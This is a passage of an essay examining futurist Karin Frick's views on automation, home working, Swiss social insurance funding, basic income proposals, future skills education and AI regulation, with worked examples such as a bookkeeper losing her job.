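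The open dispute in Switzerland is about changing the rules on home working, not evading them. According to *Angriff auf Arbeitnehmerschutz?* (Erol, 2026), Thierry Burkart, a liberal member of the upper house of parliament, wants to make them less rigid, and the left and the unions call this an attack on employee protection.

### Personal default rules

As a remedy, Frick and Gürtler proposed that people carry some of their own rules with them, using software to set personal defaults. Default rules are preset conditions that apply unless someone changes them, like the general terms of a contract. Their model was vKind, a shopping app that offers vegans only plant-based products. A worker could exclude projects that need weekend work, and a customer could exclude delivery services that pay less than the agreed union wage. Platforms such as Slack or Microsoft Teams, which already coordinate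 projects, would sort and match the rules. They hoped that something like the organic and Fairtrade labels might emerge for work.

An illustrator who finds assignments through a platform might block weekend work. If twelve projects suit her this month and five of them need work on Saturdays, the software shows her only the other seven. She takes the four she needs to cover her costs. The rule spares her decisions, as intended, and she never has to refuse a client or explain herself.

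The next month, only six projects suit her, and four need weekend work. Her rule hides those four, and the other two won't pay the rent, so she switches it off. Unlike a vegan who filters products and gives up some choice, a worker who filters projects gives up income, which people with little bargaining power can least afford. This is why labour law contains minimum standards that employees cannot sign away. A legal limit on weekend work also binds the illustrator's competitors, whereas under her personal rule the Saturday projects go to them.

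The rule would be more effective if most illustrators used it, since clients would then have to move their deadlines or pay more. But that is collective bargaining, which needs an organisation to keep people to the rule when work is scarce. The platform might not help either, because a company that pays for Teams has no obvious interest in software that makes its staff harder to reach on Saturdays.

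The study's discussion of social protection offers a partial answer. Frick and Gürtler saw opportunities for state or private insurance and for services from unions or newer networks such as LinkedIn. Coworking providers and telephone companies might also sell protection to digital workers. Insurance against bad months would let the illustrator leave her rule switched on, but Frick and Gürtler do not say who would pay for it. Private insurers would attract the people who expect the most bad months, which would drive up premiums. The workers who most need cover might then be unable to afford it without a subsidy or a requirement that everyone join.

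### The metaverse and the chair

Frick and Gürtler's least successful prediction was that people would increasingly work with three-dimensional images in the shared virtual spaces of the metaverse. They named Facebook's Horizon Workrooms, where colleagues meet as avatars, as a central system for companies. Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced in January 2026 that it would close Workrooms as a separate app the following month. Companies have managed well enough with ordinary screens. According to Bitkom's *KI übernimmt Büroaufgaben* (2026), 53% of German companies often use chats or programs such as Teams, and one in five plans to use AI agents in the office. The mistake doesn't undermine the scenarios, because people with a fast connection can work remotely without a virtual room.

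The study also drew on the metaverse for its advice on furniture. It argued that if work resembles gaming, e-sports players know best how to sit at a screen for hours, and the gaming chair should replace the desk as the most important piece of office furniture. It offered no ergonomic evidence for this. For the furniture dealers behind the study, sales of a new kind of chair would partly make up for lost sales of desks and shelves. Offices will still need shelves for some time, because Bitkom found that German offices are holding on to paper, letters and even fax machines.

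## What she says about income, education, rules and free time

Frick thinks people fear losing a secure livelihood, power or privileges, and that these fears are partly justified. She does not think they fear technology as such, and she asked Bhend who is afraid of a better pacemaker or a new medication. The managers in her story about generative AI mainly lost influence. Employees may lose much more. For elipsLife, she summed up their fear as "No work, no job, no money, no existence."

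She blames a social system that depends on income from paid work. In Switzerland, most households live on wages, and wages also fund much of the insurance meant to help people when their wages stop.

### What disappears with one salary

A 40-year-old bookkeeper without children who earns the Swiss median wage for a full-time job can serve as an example. In 2024, that wage was 7,024 francs a month before deductions, according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office's *In 2024, the gross median wage was CHF 7024* (2025). The employer deducts half of the social insurance contributions from the wage and pays the other half itself, according to the federal social insurance office (Bundesamt für Sozialversicherungen). The table uses the official 2026 rates from *Schweizerische Sozialversicherungen* (2026).

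| Insurance | Rate, both halves | Francs a month |
|---|---|---|
| Old age and survivors (AHV) | 8.7% | 611 |
| Disability (IV) | 1.4% | 98 |
| Income during military service and parental leave (EO) | 0.5% | 35 |
| Unemployment (ALV) | 2.2% | 155 |
| Total | 12.8% | 899 |

The bookkeeper and the employer also pay into an occupational pension, which is the bookkeeper's own retirement savings. At this age the legal minimum contribution is 10% of the part of the salary between 26,460 and 90,720 francs a year, which is 482 francs a month for this bookkeeper. The employer has to pay at least half.

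When the job ends, the bookkeeper loses about 6,330 francs a month in pay, before tax and smaller deductions, along with the pension savings. Unemployment insurance then pays 70% of the insured wage, or 4,917 francs. According to the Bundesamt für Sozialversicherungen's *Sozialversicherungen der Schweiz* (2026), the rate is 80% for disabled people, people on low wages and people with children to support.

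When a bookkeeper becomes unemployed, the unemployment fund loses 155 francs a month in contributions and has to pay out 4,917. Covering that payment takes the contributions of about 32 people on the median wage. This is manageable with unemployment at 2.8%, as in 2025, but much harder if many jobs disappear at once.

The other funds lose less at first, because the unemployment fund also pays social insurance contributions. They lose more if the benefits run out before the bookkeeper finds work. People without a job pay contributions based on their wealth and pension income. Someone with little of either pays 530 francs a year for old-age, disability and income-replacement insurance together, compared with the 8,935 francs that the bookkeeper and the employer used to pay.

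A company that replaces the bookkeeper with software also saves about 690 francs a month in employer social insurance contributions, because it owes none on software. These contributions add about a tenth to the cost of employing a person, which is one argument for taxing automation.

Swiss social insurance as a whole received 221 billion francs in 2024, of which 167 billion came from contributions by insured people and employers. About 32 billion of those contributions were health insurance premiums, which people pay per head regardless of income, so roughly 60% of the total depends on earnings. Frick is right that the system depends on earned income, but the collapse in earnings she warns of has not begun. The income on which people pay old-age contributions rose from 394 billion francs in 2020 to an estimated 454 billion in 2025.

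### Her confidence in Switzerland

Frick told Bhend that the consequences of technology differ by social class and country. She thought Switzerland was well placed because it has many very well-educated people who can keep up and is wealthy enough for a welfare state that supports those who cannot.

The argument from wealth is stronger. In 2020 the public sector put almost 10 billion francs into the unemployment fund, because the federal government paid the extra cost of short-time work during the pandemic. Old-age insurance already gets 28% of its income from public money, including value-added tax. Switzerland could probably afford to spend more on social protection, since it spends less than most comparable countries (26.7% of economic output, against 31.5% in France).

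But the pandemic was temporary. The unemployment fund had about 8 billion francs in capital at the end of 2025. If its benefit payments doubled and stayed at that level, the money would last about 14 months, or less once lost contributions are counted. The state would then have to use taxes, some of which also come from wages. Switzerland's wealth would help the unemployed only if the state could tax the people and companies that earn money from the machines.

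Frick's confidence in education is harder to share after the rise in unemployment among programmers. It also depends on companies continuing to train people instead of spending the money on AI. Frick did not tell elipsLife what socio-political risks she expected from such a shift, but she may have meant that when people's skills lose their value, a country has more people to support and fewer who can pay for it.

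### Basic income

Frick's three interviews from 2024 contain no proposal for how people would get money if they could no longer earn a living, and no mention of a tax on automation or a shorter working week. No statement by her for or against a basic income is easy to find, even from around June 2016, when Swiss voters clearly rejected one.

A conference on basic income took place at Frick's institute, the GDI, on 4 May 2016, a month before the vote. Frick does not appear in the programme, which is given in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Future of Work* (2016). David Bosshart, then head of the GDI, opened the day by predicting that robots and AI would make more than half of all jobs redundant within twenty years, according to the Citizen's Income Trust's *Highlights of a conference on the future of work in Zurich*. Halfway through that period, the number of people in work in Switzerland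 has risen from 4.89 million in 2015 to 5.36 million in 2025, although new jobs could have offset the loss of old ones.

The backers of the 2016 initiative suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult. For the roughly 7.3 million people in Switzerland aged 20 or over, that would cost about 220 billion francs a year, as much as all social insurance received in 2024 and a quarter of the country's economic output. The net cost would be lower because the basic income would replace part of existing pensions and benefits. But a state could pay for this from taxes on machines only if the economy produced a great deal with little labour.

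*99 %* (Kromp and Gulnerits, 2025), a magazine cover story, reports that Peter Kirchschläger, an ethicist and theologian at the University of Lucerne, considers a massive reduction in paid work realistic within about five years. He goes further in the University of Lucerne's *Between 50 and 70 percent of today's schoolchildren will not have a job* (2025). Frick gives no such percentage and no date.

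Kirchschläger proposes a basic income high enough to live on in dignity. In return, people would spend "society time" on a useful task of their choice, unless they were running a business, doing research or working on innovations. He would start in the regions that lose the most paid work and finance the scheme by taxing companies that earn billions from data-based services. He argues that there will be more to distribute because machines work around the clock, without holidays or illness.

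An interviewer asked Kirchschläger whether a brothel owner would count as an entrepreneur and be exempt from society time. He conceded that people would disagree about the social value of a brothel, but he wanted to keep the rules very open. Open rules make the scheme easier to run but weaken the condition, since anyone could register a small company to avoid society time.

Kirchschläger agrees with Frick that a few corporations should not decide how society uses the technology, but they disagree about education and care. Frick counts on well-educated people to keep up, whereas Kirchschläger calls it irresponsible to tell people to get more training when nobody knows what jobs there will be. She hopes that robots will give carers more time for patients, but he doubts that hospitals will still want to pay anyone to talk to patients.

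### Whether people will get the new work

Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London, shares Frick's worry about income but explains the loss of work differently. In the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *When work is no longer the benchmark* (2024), he says Britain's economy is more than a hundred times larger than it was 300 years ago. People moved from farms to factories and then to offices, and their work entitled them to a share of the economy. He argues that machines will now do many of the new tasks as well. For example, satellite navigation makes a human driver better, but once software drives the car, better navigation only improves the software.

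Susskind disagrees with Frick here, because her idea of regrouped jobs assumes that people will do at least some of the new tasks. If Susskind is right, regrouping will provide less and less work. He is also more optimistic than Frick about the result. He calls the question of how to share the economic pie a luxury problem, because earlier generations struggled to make it big enough. That is true of a country as a whole, but it does little to help a bookkeeper whose benefits have run out.

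Susskind and Carl Benedikt Frey of the University of Oxford both spoke at the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's conference on AI and work on 12 March 2025. Frick was not among the speakers in the programme, which is in the institute's *Highway to Heaven?* (2025). Frey's talk was about how AI will disrupt labour markets and how people can decide whether this damages society or makes it more prosperous. Frick also thinks the outcome depends on social choices.

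Frey differs from her mainly in the evidence he uses. He co-wrote the 2013 Oxford study, which estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. The study assessed what machines could do, although economiesuisse cites it as a forecast of job losses. His book *The Technology Trap* also describes how many workers in early industrial Britain lost out for decades while the economy grew, which Frick's historical comparisons leave out. A society can therefore take a generation or more to share the gains from growth.

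Other economists reject the premise that paid work will run short. Against that premise, Kromp and Gulnerits cite a World Economic Forum forecast that 92 million jobs will disappear worldwide by 2030 and 170 million new ones will appear. Someone who believes this forecast can still accept Frick's main claim, which is only about what would happen if earned income disappeared, while disputing how likely that is.

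### What children should learn

Frick has said little about education beyond praising Swiss schooling and saying she expects people to need more social skills. Her colleague Jakub Samochowiec wrote the GDI's detailed study of the subject, including its recommendations. The Jacobs Foundation, which supports children's development, commissioned it, and Frick was one of four people on the study's research board.

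*Future Skills* (Samochowiec, 2020) starts from a model by the futurist Jim Dator, who sorted company forecasts, government plans and science fiction into four types: continued growth, collapse, discipline and transformation. Samochowiec thought the model paid too little attention to how a society uses its technology, so he replaced it with two questions about Switzerland in 2050, which give four scenarios.

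| | People lose some of today's freedoms | People keep today's freedoms |
|---|---|---|
| Many people lack essentials | Collapse | Gig Economy Precariat |
| Everyone has essentials | Net Zero | Fully Automated AI Luxury |

In the Collapse scenario, world trade has broken down and people grow potatoes on football pitches. In Net Zero, people accept strict limits on their lives to stop climate change. Machines do much of the work in the other two scenarios. In Gig Economy Precariat, a small group keeps the gains and everyone else competes for scarce assignments as digital day labourers. These workers are much poorer than the experts with Teslas in the 2022 study. In Fully Automated AI Luxury, everyone shares the gains.

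Samochowiec held a workshop on each scenario, interviewed experts and asked what skills people would need. Some skills are useful mainly in one scenario, for example making fire or removing a chip from a circuit board after a collapse. Others are useful in every scenario, above all motivating oneself, believing that one's actions make a difference, and making decisions in a group.

He also wanted children to be able to shape the future, and he sorted the skills they would need into three groups. "Knowing" means understanding the present and learning new things quickly. "Wanting" means working out one's own goals and having new ideas that also serve the community. "Doing" covers practical, organisational and social skills. Children could learn these through group projects they choose themselves.

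The evidence on schools is thin. Samochowiec recruited teachers through associations' newsletters, and 169 rated how well their schools taught each skill. Most averages were between 3.5 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. As he points out, the teachers were comparing their schools with their own ideals, so a low score could come from a poor school or a demanding teacher. He did not test whether children with these skills do better later, and no study could yet test whether the skills will help them in 2050.

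The two scenarios with advanced machines are the most useful for judging Frick's confidence. They differ in who gets the proceeds. Better schools might help one day labourer beat another to an assignment, but they would not create more assignments. Education cannot replace the lost income, though it can prepare people to argue for a fairer distribution, as Samochowiec hopes.

### Rules for AI

Frick rejects the idea that regulation holds back innovation. She told Bhend that without regulation, reaching a goal often takes too long. If a country decides to ban plastic in five years, for example, companies know what to expect and can develop alternatives. In her view, the law should set the framework and leave the solutions open.

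She wants stricter rules for AI where the risk is greater. She told elipsLife that AI could become a "mega black box" that makes many decisions and that nobody understands, and that there would always be someone who wanted to control it. She therefore understood the demand for transparency and an approval process, and pointed out that drug companies have to prove their products have no serious side effects.

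An approval process can fit her principle, since a regulator can demand safety without telling a company how to achieve it. A plastic ban is easy to check, and a medicine has a limited number of approved uses, but the same chatbot may write a love letter and help with a diagnosis. A regulator would have to test it separately for the riskiest uses or approve it without knowing how people will use it.

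In 2024, Frick considered liability for AI's mistakes unresolved. She asked who pays if a chatbot's information costs a customer a lot of money, or if a wrong diagnosis harms a patient. She expected the lack of rules to slow AI down in some industries. The effect on jobs could depend on who is liable. A hospital has more reason to keep a doctor who checks an AI's work if the hospital, rather than the software company, is liable for the AI's mistakes.

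On labelling, she reported public demand for people to be able to recognise any AI that looks and speaks like a human. She also told the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute that it will become possible to prove the origin of texts, images and videos, as it is with food.

Her trust in rules seems at odds with the 2022 study, in which she and Gürtler doubted that the state could enforce labour law in thousands of home offices. This is partly because an authority can examine a few large AI developers before they release a product much more easily than it can inspect every home office. Enforcing labels is more like enforcing labour law in home offices, because an employee can copy a chatbot's answer into an email without a label and nobody is there to check.

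None of these rules would protect earned income. An AI system could pass every safety test, carry a clear label and come from a fully insured maker, and still do the bookkeeper's job. Frick's call for democratic limits is broad enough to include rules about jobs, but she has not proposed any.

### What to do with the time

Frick told elipsLife that, at best, progress gives people more freedom. Thanks to electricity, nobody has to fetch wood before cooking. If software makes work more efficient, people and companies have to ask what to do with the capacity they gain. She doubted that producing more goods with more energy was a good idea.

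An employer can also use the gain to cut hours or staff, and the choice matters for social insurance. Suppose software saves a fifth of the work in an office of ten people. If all ten work four days a week for the same pay, the funds receive the same contributions as before. If the company dismisses two of them and the other eight keep their usual hours, the funds lose a fifth of the contributions, and the two who were dismissed have more free time but less money to enjoy it. A shorter week at full pay would therefore help with both income and free time, but the company wouldn't save on wages, and Frick says that businesses mainly want to cut costs.

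Kirchschläger worries more than Frick about what people would lose besides money. Paid work gives the day a structure and teaches people to get on with others they did not choose. He designed society time to preserve these benefits. Samochowiec sees a similar difficulty in his luxury scenario, where people can do anything and have to find a purpose for themselves. Frick leaves it to individuals and companies to find an answer.

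In her best-known remark on the subject, Frick told Bhend that people should think about what they want to do with "the time we've gained". She meant the healthy years after retirement, which technology has extended. Retired people are a poor model for workers who lose their jobs, because retirees have a pension and usually expected to stop working. Their free time also depends on other people's jobs. In 2025 there were 43 old-age pensioners for every 100 people paying contributions.
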